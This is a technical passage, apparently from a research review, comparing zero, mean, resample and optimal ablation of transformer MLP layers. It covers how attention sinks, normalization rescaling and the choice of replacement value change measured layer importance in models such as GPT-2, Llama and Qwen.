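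The mislabeling also affects the tests in the paper that do resemble zeroing. Setting the weights of two of the nine supposedly redundant layers to zero raised perplexity to about 969,000, and doing the same to all nine raised it above 15 million. The nine include layers 0 and 29, and the pair may include one of them. Because other models do so badly without their first layer, these results are weak evidence about the other seven.

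### Likelihood scores and generated answers

The scoring method can change which layers appear important, even when the model and the questions stay the same. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, pruned whole layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU with three scoring methods. Two compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, and the third has the model generate text until it reaches an answer. With the probability methods, accuracy fell mainly when they pruned the earliest layers. With generation, it also fell substantially when they pruned middle or deep layers.

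One reason may be that errors accumulate during generation. Suppose pruning a layer gives each step of a solution a 5% chance of going wrong. That adds only about 0.05 to the loss per step, but a 20-step solution would contain at least one error 64% of the time. Some of the fall could also come from answers in the wrong format, which an automatic scorer marks as incorrect.

Math results show a similar pattern. On MathQA, which Song and colleagues scored by likelihood, pruning a layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B reduced accuracy by at most 0.06, or 0.08 with a related score. On GSM8K, where the same model had to write out its solutions, pruning some layers reduced accuracy by 0.6 or more. The scoring method may not explain the whole gap, because the datasets differ and accuracy can't fall much if it starts near chance. But these results make it risky to conclude from likelihood scores that a model can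 do without its middle layers.

Which layers matter also depends on the task. When LLaMA-3.1-8B had to look up a value stored under a key, pruning one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 0.8, while pruning any later layer had almost no effect. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by more than 0.5 when Song and colleagues pruned layer 6, 23 or 35. These layers fall in the early, middle and late thirds of the model, so averaging over each third would hide their individual effects.

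### Layers that matter for math

Nepal and colleagues also found damage concentrated in particular layers. They zeroed all the weights of one layer at a time and had the models write solutions to math problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH500. Zeroing layer 23 in Qwen2.5-7B, or layer 15 or 18 in Llama-3.1-8B, did the most damage, cutting accuracy by 60–80%. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, the largest drop was only 10–30%. That range probably leaves out the very first layers, because the models couldn't write coherent text without them.

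A model can fail while staying fluent. In one example, Qwen was given a problem in which Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes and had to find how many hours she needs for 120 pages. With layer 23 zeroed, it correctly calculated 0.4 pages per minute and set up the right division, 120/0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. Almost every token in the solution is still plausible, so its average likelihood might hardly change even though the answer is wrong.

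Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning needs specialized layers and that factual recall doesn't. But a math solution also takes more steps than a trivia answer, so some of the difference between the two tasks could come from errors accumulating over those steps. Accumulation can't explain why layer 23 stands out among its neighbors, though, because it only enlarges differences that already exist between layers.

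The component responsible for the damage varied by layer. In Llama's layer 18, zeroing the MLP alone did about as much damage as removing the whole layer, while zeroing attention did very little. In Llama's layer 15 and Qwen's layer 23, both components contributed. In layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, by contrast, Song and colleagues found that pruning a single attention head could lower accuracy by about 0.6. Removing a whole layer can't show whether the damage comes from the MLP, attention or both.

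The critical layers stayed the same in the base, instruction-tuned, distilled and reinforcement-learning versions of both models. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the change that fine-tuning caused in Phi-3.5-mini, because Nepal and colleagues looked at very large drops, while Vashistha and colleagues counted any change in accuracy. Fine-tuning could easily rearrange the small effects and leave the largest ones in place.

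### The same MLP at different tokens

The seven-neuron token groups in GPT-2 Small show how much one MLP's importance can vary within ordinary text. Zeroing the last MLP layer's output raised perplexity by 16.9% overall, with large differences between the groups:

| Active neurons | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, MLP zeroed | Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of seven | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% | 0.36 |
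| All seven | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% | 0.10 |

The first row consists largely of function words such as "the" and "to", after which the model predicts the next token quite well. Perplexity rises by 4.0 points in the second row and only 2.3 in the first, but the first row has the larger percentage increase and the larger increase in loss. Which kind of token the MLP matters more for therefore depends on the measure.

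*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* also reports that, where all seven neurons are active, the MLP reduces the average probability of the correct token to 0.85 times its value without the MLP. The paper takes this as a sign that the MLP's contribution there is noise or slightly harmful. But zeroing the MLP still raises perplexity in these cases, so by that standard measure the model predicts better with the MLP.

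These findings can both be true because loss depends on the logarithm of the probability. Suppose an MLP lowers the probability of one correct token from 0.9 to 0.7 and raises that of another from 0.001 to 0.01. The average probability falls, but so does the total loss, because the first change adds 0.25 and the second removes 2.30. The MLP in GPT-2 may be doing something similar, reducing confidence in some easy predictions while preventing very bad ones.

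The seven-neuron pattern didn't appear in the same form in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large, so this way of grouping tokens may not carry over to other models. The broader point that a layer's importance varies by token doesn't depend on this grouping, since Gemma's layers 19–21 also matter much more at some tokens than at others.

A score can also improve when a layer the model needs for its task is removed. The distance probe that Hackett and colleagues trained on their robot-control model may be an example. It did better without the last three MLPs, perhaps because those MLPs convert information about the scene into commands for the robot, which makes the distances harder to read. If so, zeroing them would make the robot perform worse even though the probe improves.

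### Why the middle can be robust and still be the best place for MLPs

When Ikeda and colleagues trained models from scratch, concentrating the MLPs in the middle 70% of layers worked better than spreading them evenly. In their 24-layer version with MLPs in only the middle 16 layers, those MLPs had to be about 1.5 times as wide to keep the number of parameters the same. So even if a trained model still works after MLPs in its middle layers are deleted, it doesn't follow that models should be built with smaller MLPs there.

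The two results are compatible because zeroing tests a trained model whose other layers can't adapt, while training from scratch shows where MLP parameters are most useful when every layer can adapt.

The MLP that raises the loss most when zeroed is not necessarily the best place to add parameters. Suppose the first MLP in a trained model does a simple conversion that every later layer relies on, so zeroing it raises the loss by 3. The 16 middle MLPs do harder work that overlaps a good deal, so zeroing any one of them raises the loss by only 0.05. Widening the first MLP would barely lower the loss, because it already does its simple job well, while using the extra parameters to widen the middle MLPs would lower the loss by 0.10.

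A new model without early MLPs could still learn to do the conversion by dividing it among the embedding, the attention layers and the first remaining MLP. Similarly, a model that tolerates losing any single middle MLP may still need the middle MLPs as a group. If 16 MLPs do overlapping work, removing one may do little harm, but removing all 16 would remove the work they share.

The damage from zeroing MLPs at different depths is therefore a poor guide to how wide each MLP should be in a new model. Wietrzykowski did use it to set the widths in a 12-layer model, giving wide MLPs to the layers that correspond to the "critical" ones in SmolLM2 and narrow MLPs to those that correspond to the "redundant" ones. Training this model in stages gave a validation loss of 0.127, against 0.599 when all layers trained together. But both versions had the same MLP widths, so the comparison tests the training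 schedule, not the choice of widths.

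## Why a zero can mislead about importance

The damage from an ablation measures a component's importance only if the replacement value removes the component's information and does nothing else. But zeroing an MLP's output can also leave the residual stream in a state that later layers never received during training. Some of the damage may then come from that state rather than from the loss of what the MLP computed.

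*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero-ablation for its main experiments but acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) makes the more general point that a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so every ablation has to replace that output with some value.

### Lost information and false information

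*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways an ablation can hurt a model. Deletion removes information that the original output carried about the input, and spoofing inserts false information. A spoofed value can make the model process the text as if it were a different text. It can also contradict what other components carry, giving later layers a combination of values that never occurred in training, so their outputs may become incoherent.

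Suppose a model has to predict whether the next word will be French or English, and its evidence comes from one MLP, which adds a vector of length 10 for French text and nothing for English text. The intact model gives the right language a probability of 99%, for a loss of 0.01. Zeroing the MLP makes every text look English, so when the text is French, the model gives French a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.61. If half the texts are French, the average loss is 2.31. A model with no evidence could give each language 50%, for a loss of 0.69. So about 0.7 of the increase in loss comes from deletion, the loss of the evidence, and about 1.6 comes from spoofing, because the model treats the zero as evidence of English.

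In a real model, nobody knows in advance what a zero will convey to later layers, so Li and Janson compare zero with other constants. Any replacement that doesn't depend on the input, including zero, removes all of the component's information about that input. They call this total ablation. If the model does better with some other constant than with zero, the extra damage from zero can't be due to missing information, because the other constant is equally uninformative. For typical components of GPT-2 Small on one task, Li and Janson found that this extra damage made up most of the damage from zeroing. Even the best constant may leave some spoofing, since every possible value may convey something to later layers.

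A zero can also make a model look better than it should. *Through the Looking Glass* describes tests that keep only the components that seem to produce a prediction and replace everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were values from other inputs. According to the paper, zeroing also removes components that normally lower the predicted token's logit, so that logit can be higher than in the intact model.

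### The constant part of an output

An MLP output has a part that is the same for every text and a part that varies:

```
m(x) = μ + δ(x)
```

Here μ is the average output over some set of texts, and only δ(x) can carry information about the current text. Zero-ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, makes this point about heads. In the classic MLP layer, the output bias b_down contributes to μ. Layers without biases can also have a nonzero average. For example, ReLU activations are never negative, so they don't average to zero.

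Removing μ can do damage because later layers learned their weights with μ present. Ignoring normalization, suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(s − 10), where s is the size of the stream along one direction. The MLP being tested contributes 10 to s, plus or minus 1 depending on the text, and a second MLP contributes 0 or 3. If the first MLP contributes its average of 10, the neuron's activation is 0 or 3, which matches the second MLP's contribution. If the first MLP is zeroed, s is at most 3 and the neuron never activates. Zeroing the first MLP therefore blocks information from the second, and the resulting damage counts toward the first MLP's measured importance.

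In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) found what looks like a real case in the attention layers of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another, and then removed pieces to see which a prediction needs. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Three pieces of the last layer's attention output matrix take part in that prediction at the position of "v", and one of them acts like a bias. Removing only the other two lowered the probability to 0.498. Removing the bias-like piece essentially destroyed the model's performance.

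Bushnaq and colleagues think this piece matters because it sets the typical size of activations and feeds many later computations, not because it does anything sophisticated. Someone who zeroed the whole attention output would see a catastrophic loss and might conclude that the last layer's attention works out which bracket to close. The 0.498 suggests that this attention contributes little to that choice.

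The attention output of the layer before it also has a bias-like piece, but keeping only that piece cut the probability of ">" below 0.001. This figure isn't directly comparable with 0.498 because it comes from a harsher test, in which an optimizer also disables seemingly unimportant pieces in the most damaging combination it can find. But an ordinary ablation of this layer's pieces also lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02. The model still predicted some kind of bracket, and the probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279, as we would expect if the model had lost a specific fact about the text.

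The constant part seems to matter more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most involved in a grammatical rule, once with zeros and once with a mean value. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the means were around 0.0001 or smaller, and the damage from the two methods was almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999). In GPT-2, whose means are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. But the study appears to have averaged over all units together. If so, large positive and negative offsets could cancel, and a near-zero mean wouldn't guarantee that a whole MLP output has no constant part.

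### Rescaling through normalization

Zeroing an MLP output also changes the length of the residual stream, and with it the number by which normalization divides everything else in the stream. With y for the stream before the MLP adds its output and z for the stream after:

```
‖z‖² = ‖y‖² + 2⟨y, m⟩ + ‖m‖²
```

The inner product ⟨y, m⟩ is positive when m points in roughly the same direction as y, and negative when it points against y. After zeroing, the next layer normalizes y instead of z, which multiplies everything else in the stream by ‖z‖/‖y‖. The effect depends heavily on direction, even when the lengths of y and m stay the same:

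| Direction of m | Length of y | Length of m | Length of z | Effect of zeroing on the rest of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as y | 8 | 6 | 14 | × 1.75 |
| Perpendicular to y | 8 | 6 | 10 | × 1.25 |
| Opposite to y | 8 | 6 | 2 | × 0.25 |

An MLP that mostly erases what earlier layers wrote would belong in the last row. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a reason to expect that removing a component will generally shrink the stream. The outputs of different components are often correlated, so removing one that aligns with the stream makes the stream considerably shorter. The paper also isolates the effect of this shrinkage for attention heads. When a head was ablated and every later component was frozen at its original output, letting the normalization divisor adjust restored a significant part of the head's effect on the logits.

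Near the end of a model, a multiplier of 1.25 makes predictions more confident. If the remaining components give the right token a lead of 2 logits over its only rival, the lead grows to 2.5 and the token's probability rises from 0.88 to 0.92. If the rival leads by 2 logits instead, the right token's probability falls from 0.12 to 0.08. So rescaling can hide part of the damage or add to it. When an earlier layer is zeroed, later layers also add vectors of about their usual length to a shorter stream, so each addition has a larger relative effect.

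Other replacements also change the stream's length, and some increase it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) replaces a component's contribution with one from the opposite class of input, scaled up by a chosen factor. A small factor shortens the stream because the new vector opposes what is already there, but with a large enough factor, the squared term in the formula outweighs that opposition and the stream gets longer.

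*Every Ablation Is a Dose* counts deletion among the ablations that shrink the residual stream, and includes a control for these cases. The experimenter repeats the ablation, but makes each normalization divide by the same number it used in the intact model. The difference in damage between the two runs is the part due to rescaling.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

Zeroing an early MLP at the first token can also remove the massive activation there, and with it the attention sinks, as in the LLaMA3 8B experiment described earlier. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as using the sink if its average attention to the first token is above about 30%, and no head met that threshold after the intervention. They also measured an entropy that is low when a few directions account for nearly all the length of the token vectors. It stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02,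 because no single huge vector dominated the rest any longer.

Losing the sink matters because attention weights have to sum to one. A head with nothing useful to add must still put its weight somewhere. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the first token as a place where that weight does little harm, since the vector the head collects there is close to zero. Suppose a head puts 95% of its weight on the first token and 5% on the others. If the sink disappears and the other weights keep their proportions, their total rises to 100%. The head now writes a vector about twenty times as long into the residual stream, at positions where it used to add almost nothing.

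Very little of this damage would come from lost information about the text. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, gave Qwen3-4B questions, math problems and other texts, and found that once the massive activation had formed, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction every time. A vector that changes so little carries hardly any information about the text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe massive activations as working like implicit parameters of the model.

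The layer where the first token's vector suddenly becomes hundreds of times larger differs by model. Shi and colleagues found it at layer 2 in Mistral-7B, 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, 6 in Llama3.1-8B and 7 in Qwen3-8B. In all ten models they list, it is in the first third of the layers, so zeroing that third at every token would always include it. In Qwen3-4B, the normalization before this layer's MLP amplifies the first token more than the others, and the MLP then enlarges the difference. When they removed the MLP from this layer, large values still appeared but faded in deeper layers. When they removed the normalization instead, the massive activation persisted at a much smaller size.

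In GPT-2, the source is the first MLP, which converts the embedding of the first position into the massive coordinates. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) reports that removing this embedding largely destroyed the sink, while blanking out the first token's identity left it essentially unchanged.

The result for Llama3.1-8B is hard to reconcile with the experiment on LLaMA3 8B, where removing the first layer's MLP output was enough to prevent the massive activation. The model versions differ, and the two groups may also be identifying different stages of the activation's growth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that LLaMA3 8B is an outlier, with very large first-token vectors in almost every layer. It makes sense to plot the length of the first token's vector by layer in the model under study before choosing zones.

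Massive activations probably don't explain every fragile early MLP. Nepal and colleagues found that zeroing the MLP in layer 1 of Qwen2.5-7B or layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, both instruction-tuned, made the model fail completely, but Shi and colleagues place the sudden growth in activations in those models at layers 4 and 7.

None of these experiments measured the loss from zeroing an MLP at the first token alone. In the closest test, Shi and colleagues blanked out the first token's entire input to attention, from the layer of sudden growth onward. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 37.9%. When they fine-tuned the model with the same blanking in place, it reached 62.2%. The model seems to have depended on the first token largely because it was trained with that token present, and further training removed most of that dependence. The harm may also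 be smaller in other models, as *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites evidence that suppressing massive activations isn't always harmful.

### When zero is the right replacement

Zero is a less arbitrary choice in a transformer than it may seem, because it is the only constant that has the same effect as deleting the MLP. When the MLP's output is zero, the next layer still receives y through the residual stream. In a network without a residual stream, zeroing a layer's output would leave the next layer with no information about the input.

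The intact model computes y on every pass, and the MLP takes it as input after normalization. Zeroing the MLP sends y to the next attention layer in place of z, but the two are nearly the same if m is short compared with y. Zeroing is most likely to produce an off-distribution state where the MLP normally makes a large change to the stream, as when it writes a massive activation.

This defense works when the question is whether the layer can be deleted. Removing an MLP to make a model smaller or faster also removes its constant part and any attention sinks that depend on it, and normalization then divides by the new length. The measured damage should include all of these effects, so freezing the divisor would make the estimate worse. *Thinking Sparks!* interprets its own zero-ablations of attention heads similarly, taking large damage as evidence of "necessity under complete removal" and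 not as a faithful estimate of what the heads do.

Even for pruning, zeroing an MLP measures only the damage from deleting it and putting nothing in its place. In the small Llama-style model of Ikeda and colleagues, an MLP has about 17.2 million weights, while its average output is a vector of 1,280 numbers. An engineer could delete the MLP and keep that vector as a bias, perhaps with a separate one for the first token, and still save almost all of the MLP's parameters. If this removes most of the damage, the MLP is nearly dispensable, no matter how badly the model did when the MLP's output was set to zero.

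The defense fails when someone uses the damage to estimate how much a layer's computation about the text contributes to predictions. Li and Janson define importance by the best performance the model could have reached without the component, and zeroing measures this only if zero is the best constant to substitute. This problem especially affects comparisons between depth zones. Zeroing an early zone could do a lot of damage by disrupting the attention sinks it sets up, even if its MLPs computed little about the text, while zeroing a middle zone that starts after the massive activation has formed would not cause that damage.

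## Mean ablation and other replacement values

Zeroing an MLP output removes both its average part μ and its deviation δ(x), the part that depends on the text. To measure how much a model relies on what the MLP computes about the text, an experimenter needs a replacement that removes δ(x) and disturbs later layers as little as possible. The common choices are:

```
zero-ablation        m(x) → 0
mean ablation        m(x) → μ
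resample ablation    m(x) → m(x′)    x′ is another input, drawn at random
optimal ablation     m(x) → a*       a* is the constant that gives the lowest loss
```

None of these values depends on x, so any difference in damage between the four methods comes from how the replacement affects later layers.

### An offset that later layers need

The neuron from the previous section, ReLU(s − 10), is simple enough to test with all four replacements. The MLP under test contributes 11 or 9 to s, a second MLP contributes 0 or 3, and the four combinations are equally likely. In the intact model, the neuron's activation is 1, 0, 4 or 2. The last column gives the average squared error in that activation after each replacement.

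| Replacement | Value | Activation, second MLP at 0 | Activation, second MLP at 3 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 4 | 1.25 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Optimal | 10.25 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.69 |

Mean ablation does little harm, and zeroing does seven times as much, because the neuron depends far more on the offset of 10 than on the variation of plus or minus 1.

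The ranking isn't always this one. A simple case shows what it depends on. Suppose everything after the MLP is linear, and damage is the squared change in some output, such as a logit. Write c for the MLP's average contribution to that output and V for the variance of its contribution. Then the damage is

```
zero        V + c²
mean        V
resample    2V
optimal     V
```

Resampling produces an error of 2V because it removes one random deviation and inserts another. Zeroing is worse than resampling when the square of the constant part, c², is greater than V, and better when it is less. Li and Janson point out that the mean is also the best constant replacement in this linear case, but can be an arbitrarily poor one in a nonlinear model. When the average output is zero, zero-ablation and mean ablation are the same, and they were nearly the same for the grammatical units in Llama and Mistral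 models.

### Which outputs go into the average

"The mean" is ambiguous until the experimenter says which outputs it averages. Each choice leaves something different in the replacement.

| Average over | What the replacement still carries | What the damage measures |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens in a large mixed sample of text | Nothing about this text | Everything the MLP computes from its input |
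| Each position separately | The position in the text | What the MLP computes beyond the position |
| Each vocabulary token separately | The current token | What the MLP computes from context |
| Prompts for one task | Whatever the prompts have in common | What differs from prompt to prompt |

The third option is only a partial ablation because the replacement still depends on the input. It could be useful for the first MLP, which works mostly on the current token.

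Mean ablation can make an MLP look unimportant when the average is taken over task prompts. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 Small on indirect-object identification, with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". Suppose one MLP's output indicates that a person's name comes next. That output would be nearly the same for every prompt, so replacing it with the task average would do almost no damage. An average over Wikipedia text would lose that information, and the model might predict "the" instead of a name. Low damage with the task average would show only that the MLP doesn't help choose between Mary and John.

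Averaging by position has a different problem when prompts vary in length. If only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the average there is that prompt's own output, so the ablation removes nothing. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. They average over 20,000 prompts and leave the first token unchanged, because it is always the same padding token and carries no information about the input.

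Pooling the first token with the rest can produce an average that fits no token at all. Take a chunk of 256 tokens and an MLP that writes 1,000 along some direction at the first token, as an MLP that creates a massive activation might, and 0.5 at each of the other 255:

```
pooled mean = (255 × 0.5 + 1,000) / 256 = 4.40
```

Ordinary tokens now receive almost nine times their usual value, while the first token loses 99.6% of its own. This ablation removes the massive activation and also adds a small part of it to every other token. The result depends on chunk length, since the pooled mean would be 0.99 with 2,048-token chunks. Computing one average for the first token and another for the rest gives 1,000 and 0.5, which match every token's value exactly.

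### When the mean does more damage than zero

Since the mean keeps the offset that later layers depend on, it should usually do less damage than zero. *Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026), a preprint from the company fraQtl, reports an exception. Skipping the last MLP of Mistral 7B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 3.05, but replacing its output with the mean raised it by 4.51. If the baseline perplexity was 11.32, as Salfati reports for another experiment on the same model, loss rose by 0.24 and 0.34 respectively.

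Salfati concludes that the MLP's value lies in how its output varies from token to token, rather than in its average. That may be true, but it can't explain the gap between the two numbers, because skipping the MLP also removes all of that variation. The two runs differ only in the vector μ, so adding μ must have made the predictions worse than adding nothing.

One possible cause is the outlier in the worked example. Salfati's calibration text consists of 32 chunks of 256 tokens, so an average over all positions would include 32 first tokens. If the last MLP writes a very large vector at those tokens, perhaps to cancel a massive activation before the readout, mean ablation would add 1/256 of that vector at every token. This hypothesis would be easy to test by leaving first tokens out of the average. If the damage then fell below 3.05, the outlier was probably responsible.

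The mean can also do worse than zero without any such outlier. Suppose an MLP writes 10 at one token in ten, to promote a particular word, and nothing at the others. Its mean output is 1. Zero is exactly right for nine tokens in ten, while the mean weakly promotes that word at all nine, where it rarely belongs. The more selective an MLP is, the better zero matches its typical output.

The opposite disagreement appeared in a hobbyist's experiment on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. The experiment measured the activation of a feature, a direction in the residual stream that responded to repeated words. Zeroing one attention head cut this activation by 57%, which would suggest that the head drives the feature, but mean ablation of the same head raised it by 7%. The head's constant output may have kept the feature near the level at which it becomes active, while some other component supplied the information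 about repetition. Ablating a different head lowered a second feature's activation by about 30% with either method. The experiment covered only attention heads in a single layer and didn't measure the effects of these ablations on loss, so it illustrates how a conclusion can reverse but doesn't show how often that happens with MLPs.

### A mean that no text produces

Even a carefully computed average may be a vector that the MLP never outputs. Suppose an MLP represents the day of the week as one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle centered at the origin. The average of the seven points is zero, so mean ablation is the same as zeroing, and later layers receive a vector that corresponds to no day.

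The average is also shorter than a typical output, unless the output never varies:

```
average of ‖m‖² = ‖μ‖² + average of ‖δ‖²
```

If every output has length 10 and the mean output μ has length 6, mean ablation replaces each output with a shorter vector. This usually shortens the residual stream too, so mean ablation doesn't remove the problem of rescaling through normalization. It reduces the problem only when μ makes up a large part of the output.

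Peak ablation addresses the first of these difficulties by replacing each neuron's activation with its most common value instead of its average. In the 256-token example the peak is 0.5, and for the MLP that writes at one token in ten it is 0, so in both cases it matches most tokens. But the peak is chosen separately for each coordinate, which can produce a combination that never occurs. Suppose two coordinates are each 5 at 40% of tokens, more often than any other value, but are never both 5 at the same token. Peak ablation would still set the pair to (5, 5). For the days of the week, where all seven points are equally common, there may be no clear peak.

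### Resampling uses real outputs in the wrong context

Resampling avoids both problems with the mean because the replacement is an output the MLP actually produced, with a realistic length. But the replacement may contradict the rest of the stream. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) give an example from GPT-2 Small. Given "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", the model ranks "Yahoo" first. When they replaced the first MLP's output at the last token with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell to 95th place. They had chosen the second prompt to be similar to the first in how confidently the model answers it and how strongly each layer affects the answer.

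On a task of continuing repeated sequences, the same kind of swap dropped the correct token from first place to 3,408th and put words from the donor prompt among the top predictions. Guo and colleagues treat this as a general collapse that doesn't show what the MLP contributes. A replacement can therefore be realistic on its own and still produce an off-distribution state when the model combines it with the rest of the text.

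How much false information raises the loss depends on the mix of French and English text. In the earlier example, one MLP adds a vector of length 10 for French and nothing for English, and the intact model assigns 99% probability to the right language. Suppose the log-odds of French rise linearly with the length of the vector, so a length of 5 means even odds. The table gives the average loss for two mixes of text.

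| Replacement | Half the texts are French | One text in ten is French |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Optimal | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Zero | 2.31 | 0.47 |
| Resample | 2.31 | 0.84 |

With an even mixture, the mean length is 5, so the mean is also the best constant. Resampling makes the model predict a random language with high confidence, so it is wrong as often as with zeroing.

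When French is rare, zero is nearly right, and resampling does the most damage because it sometimes makes English texts look French. The mean length is now 1, which gives French a probability of only 2.5%, while the best constant, 2.6, gives it the correct 10%. The two now differ because probabilities don't depend linearly on the vector's length.

### Why the optimal constant never does more damage

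Let L(a) be the average loss when the experimenter fixes the MLP output at a for every text, and let a* be the value of a that minimizes L.

```
L(a*) ≤ L(0)  and  L(a*) ≤ L(μ)            by the definition of a*
L(a*) ≤ average over x′ of L(m(x′))        because no term in the average is below L(a*)
```

The first line covers replacement with zero or the mean, and the second covers resampling. The second line requires x′ to be independent of x, so that the value from the other text can be treated as a constant for the current text. Subtracting the intact model's loss from both sides gives the same inequalities for damage.

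The guarantee holds only for the measure and the texts used to choose a*. A constant tuned on news articles could do more damage on computer code than zero would, and one tuned for KL divergence may not give the best accuracy. Nobody can calculate a* directly for a real transformer, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, which may stop short of the true minimum.

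An optimized constant might also make the model solve the task in a way it normally doesn't, which would hide how much it relied on the missing component. Li and Janson acknowledge this but consider it unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping unused mechanisms would waste capacity. Still, if later layers can make up for a missing one, as Lad and colleagues suggest, a well-chosen constant may help them do so. The remaining damage would then measure how well the model can perform without the MLP, which is how Li and Janson define importance, rather than how much the MLP normally contributes.

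Li and Janson score each ablated model by how closely its predictions match the intact model's, so the measured damage can never be negative. If they scored predictions against the true next token instead, the optimal replacement constant might correct some unrelated bias, and removing the component could appear to improve the model.

### Comparing the methods in GPT-2 Small

Li and Janson applied each method to 156 components of GPT-2 Small, one at a time, on indirect-object identification. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with the output it produces when the same sentence has different names. This replaces only the information about the original names, so it is a gentler test than the others.

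| Replacement | Average damage (KL divergence) | Optimal damage as a share of this damage, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, using a better constant instead of zero removes about 89% of the damage from zeroing, and using the mean removes two thirds. None of the extra damage from zeroing can come from losing the attention sink, because Li and Janson never zeroed the first token. Exempting that token is therefore not enough to make zero a neutral replacement.

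The rank correlations measure how similarly the methods rank the components by importance. Mean ablation and resampling both match the counterfactual order fairly well, while zeroing matches it much less closely. For ranking alone, mean ablation and resampling would give similar results, even though they give different estimates of the damage.

Counterfactual ablation isn't a perfect standard, though. It removes less information than the optimal constant, so it would do less damage if missing information were the only problem. But it does slightly more damage for the median component and more than eight times as much on average. A few components probably account for most of that average. When one of them supplies a name that isn't in the sentence, it may disrupt the model more than a constant would.

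These results are mainly about attention, because the medians pool all 156 components, of which 144 are heads and only 12 are MLPs. An MLP layer contributes a much larger share of the residual stream than a single head does, so its ratios could be quite different.

Li and Janson also used the methods to test circuits, small sets of connections between components that may be enough to perform a task. For each method, they searched for the best circuit and replaced everything outside it. With 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections left intact, optimal constants gave 32% less damage than counterfactual values, 62% less than means and 88% less than resampled outputs. The choice of method also affects how an earlier circuit, which researchers had worked out by hand for the same task, compares with those found by search. With every method except optimal constants, the search found circuits with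 fewer connections and 84–85% less damage than the hand-built one, which would suggest that the researchers had missed most of what matters. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size gave only 29% less damage.

Training can also make zero a neutral value. If training randomly sets whole components to zero, later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. But as Li and Janson note, this changes the model under study and encourages components to become redundant, so each one will look less important. This method also doesn't help with models already trained in the usual way.

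### Guo and colleagues' comparison of swaps, means and zeros

Guo and colleagues give figures for one MLP at a time. On factual prompts in GPT-2 Small, they replaced the output of a layer's attention or MLP at the last token only. To compute their index, they squared the change in the correct answer's lead over a wrong one and averaged it over 500 pairs of prompts. They then divided by twice the variance of that lead between prompts. The figures for zero ablation are calculated from the differences they report.

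| Component | Swap with another prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.078 |
| Attention in layer 9 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

For both components, a swap changes the answer more than zero or the mean does. Guo and colleagues care most about this result, which they interpret as evidence that the component carries content specific to the prompt. Because the result holds for the mean as well as for zero, it doesn't depend on a peculiarity of zeroing.

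They call the mean a gentler replacement than zero, but their figures show the opposite. For the first MLP, the difference may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the mean runs from 0.078 to 0.132. For the attention layer, the interval runs from 0.022 to 0.033, well above the 0.009 for zeroing. One reason may be that the index counts any change in the answer's lead, including an improvement, so a large value doesn't always mean damage.

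The figures also conflict with the linear case, where a swap can do at most twice as much damage as zeroing because 2V is never more than twice V + c². The ratio was 2.31 in an earlier run on the first MLP and reached 5.37 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the computation after these MLPs must be far from linear, at least for changes this large. Guo and colleagues' mathematical argument for separating an MLP's content from its constant part assumes that this later computation is approximately linear. Their description of what the first MLP contributes is plausible, but the argument doesn't strongly support it.

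Zeroing also leaves this MLP's importance unclear. Guo and colleagues rank it ninth of 24 components by zeroing in their main results, but describe it as first in an appendix.

### The replacement decides what the test asks

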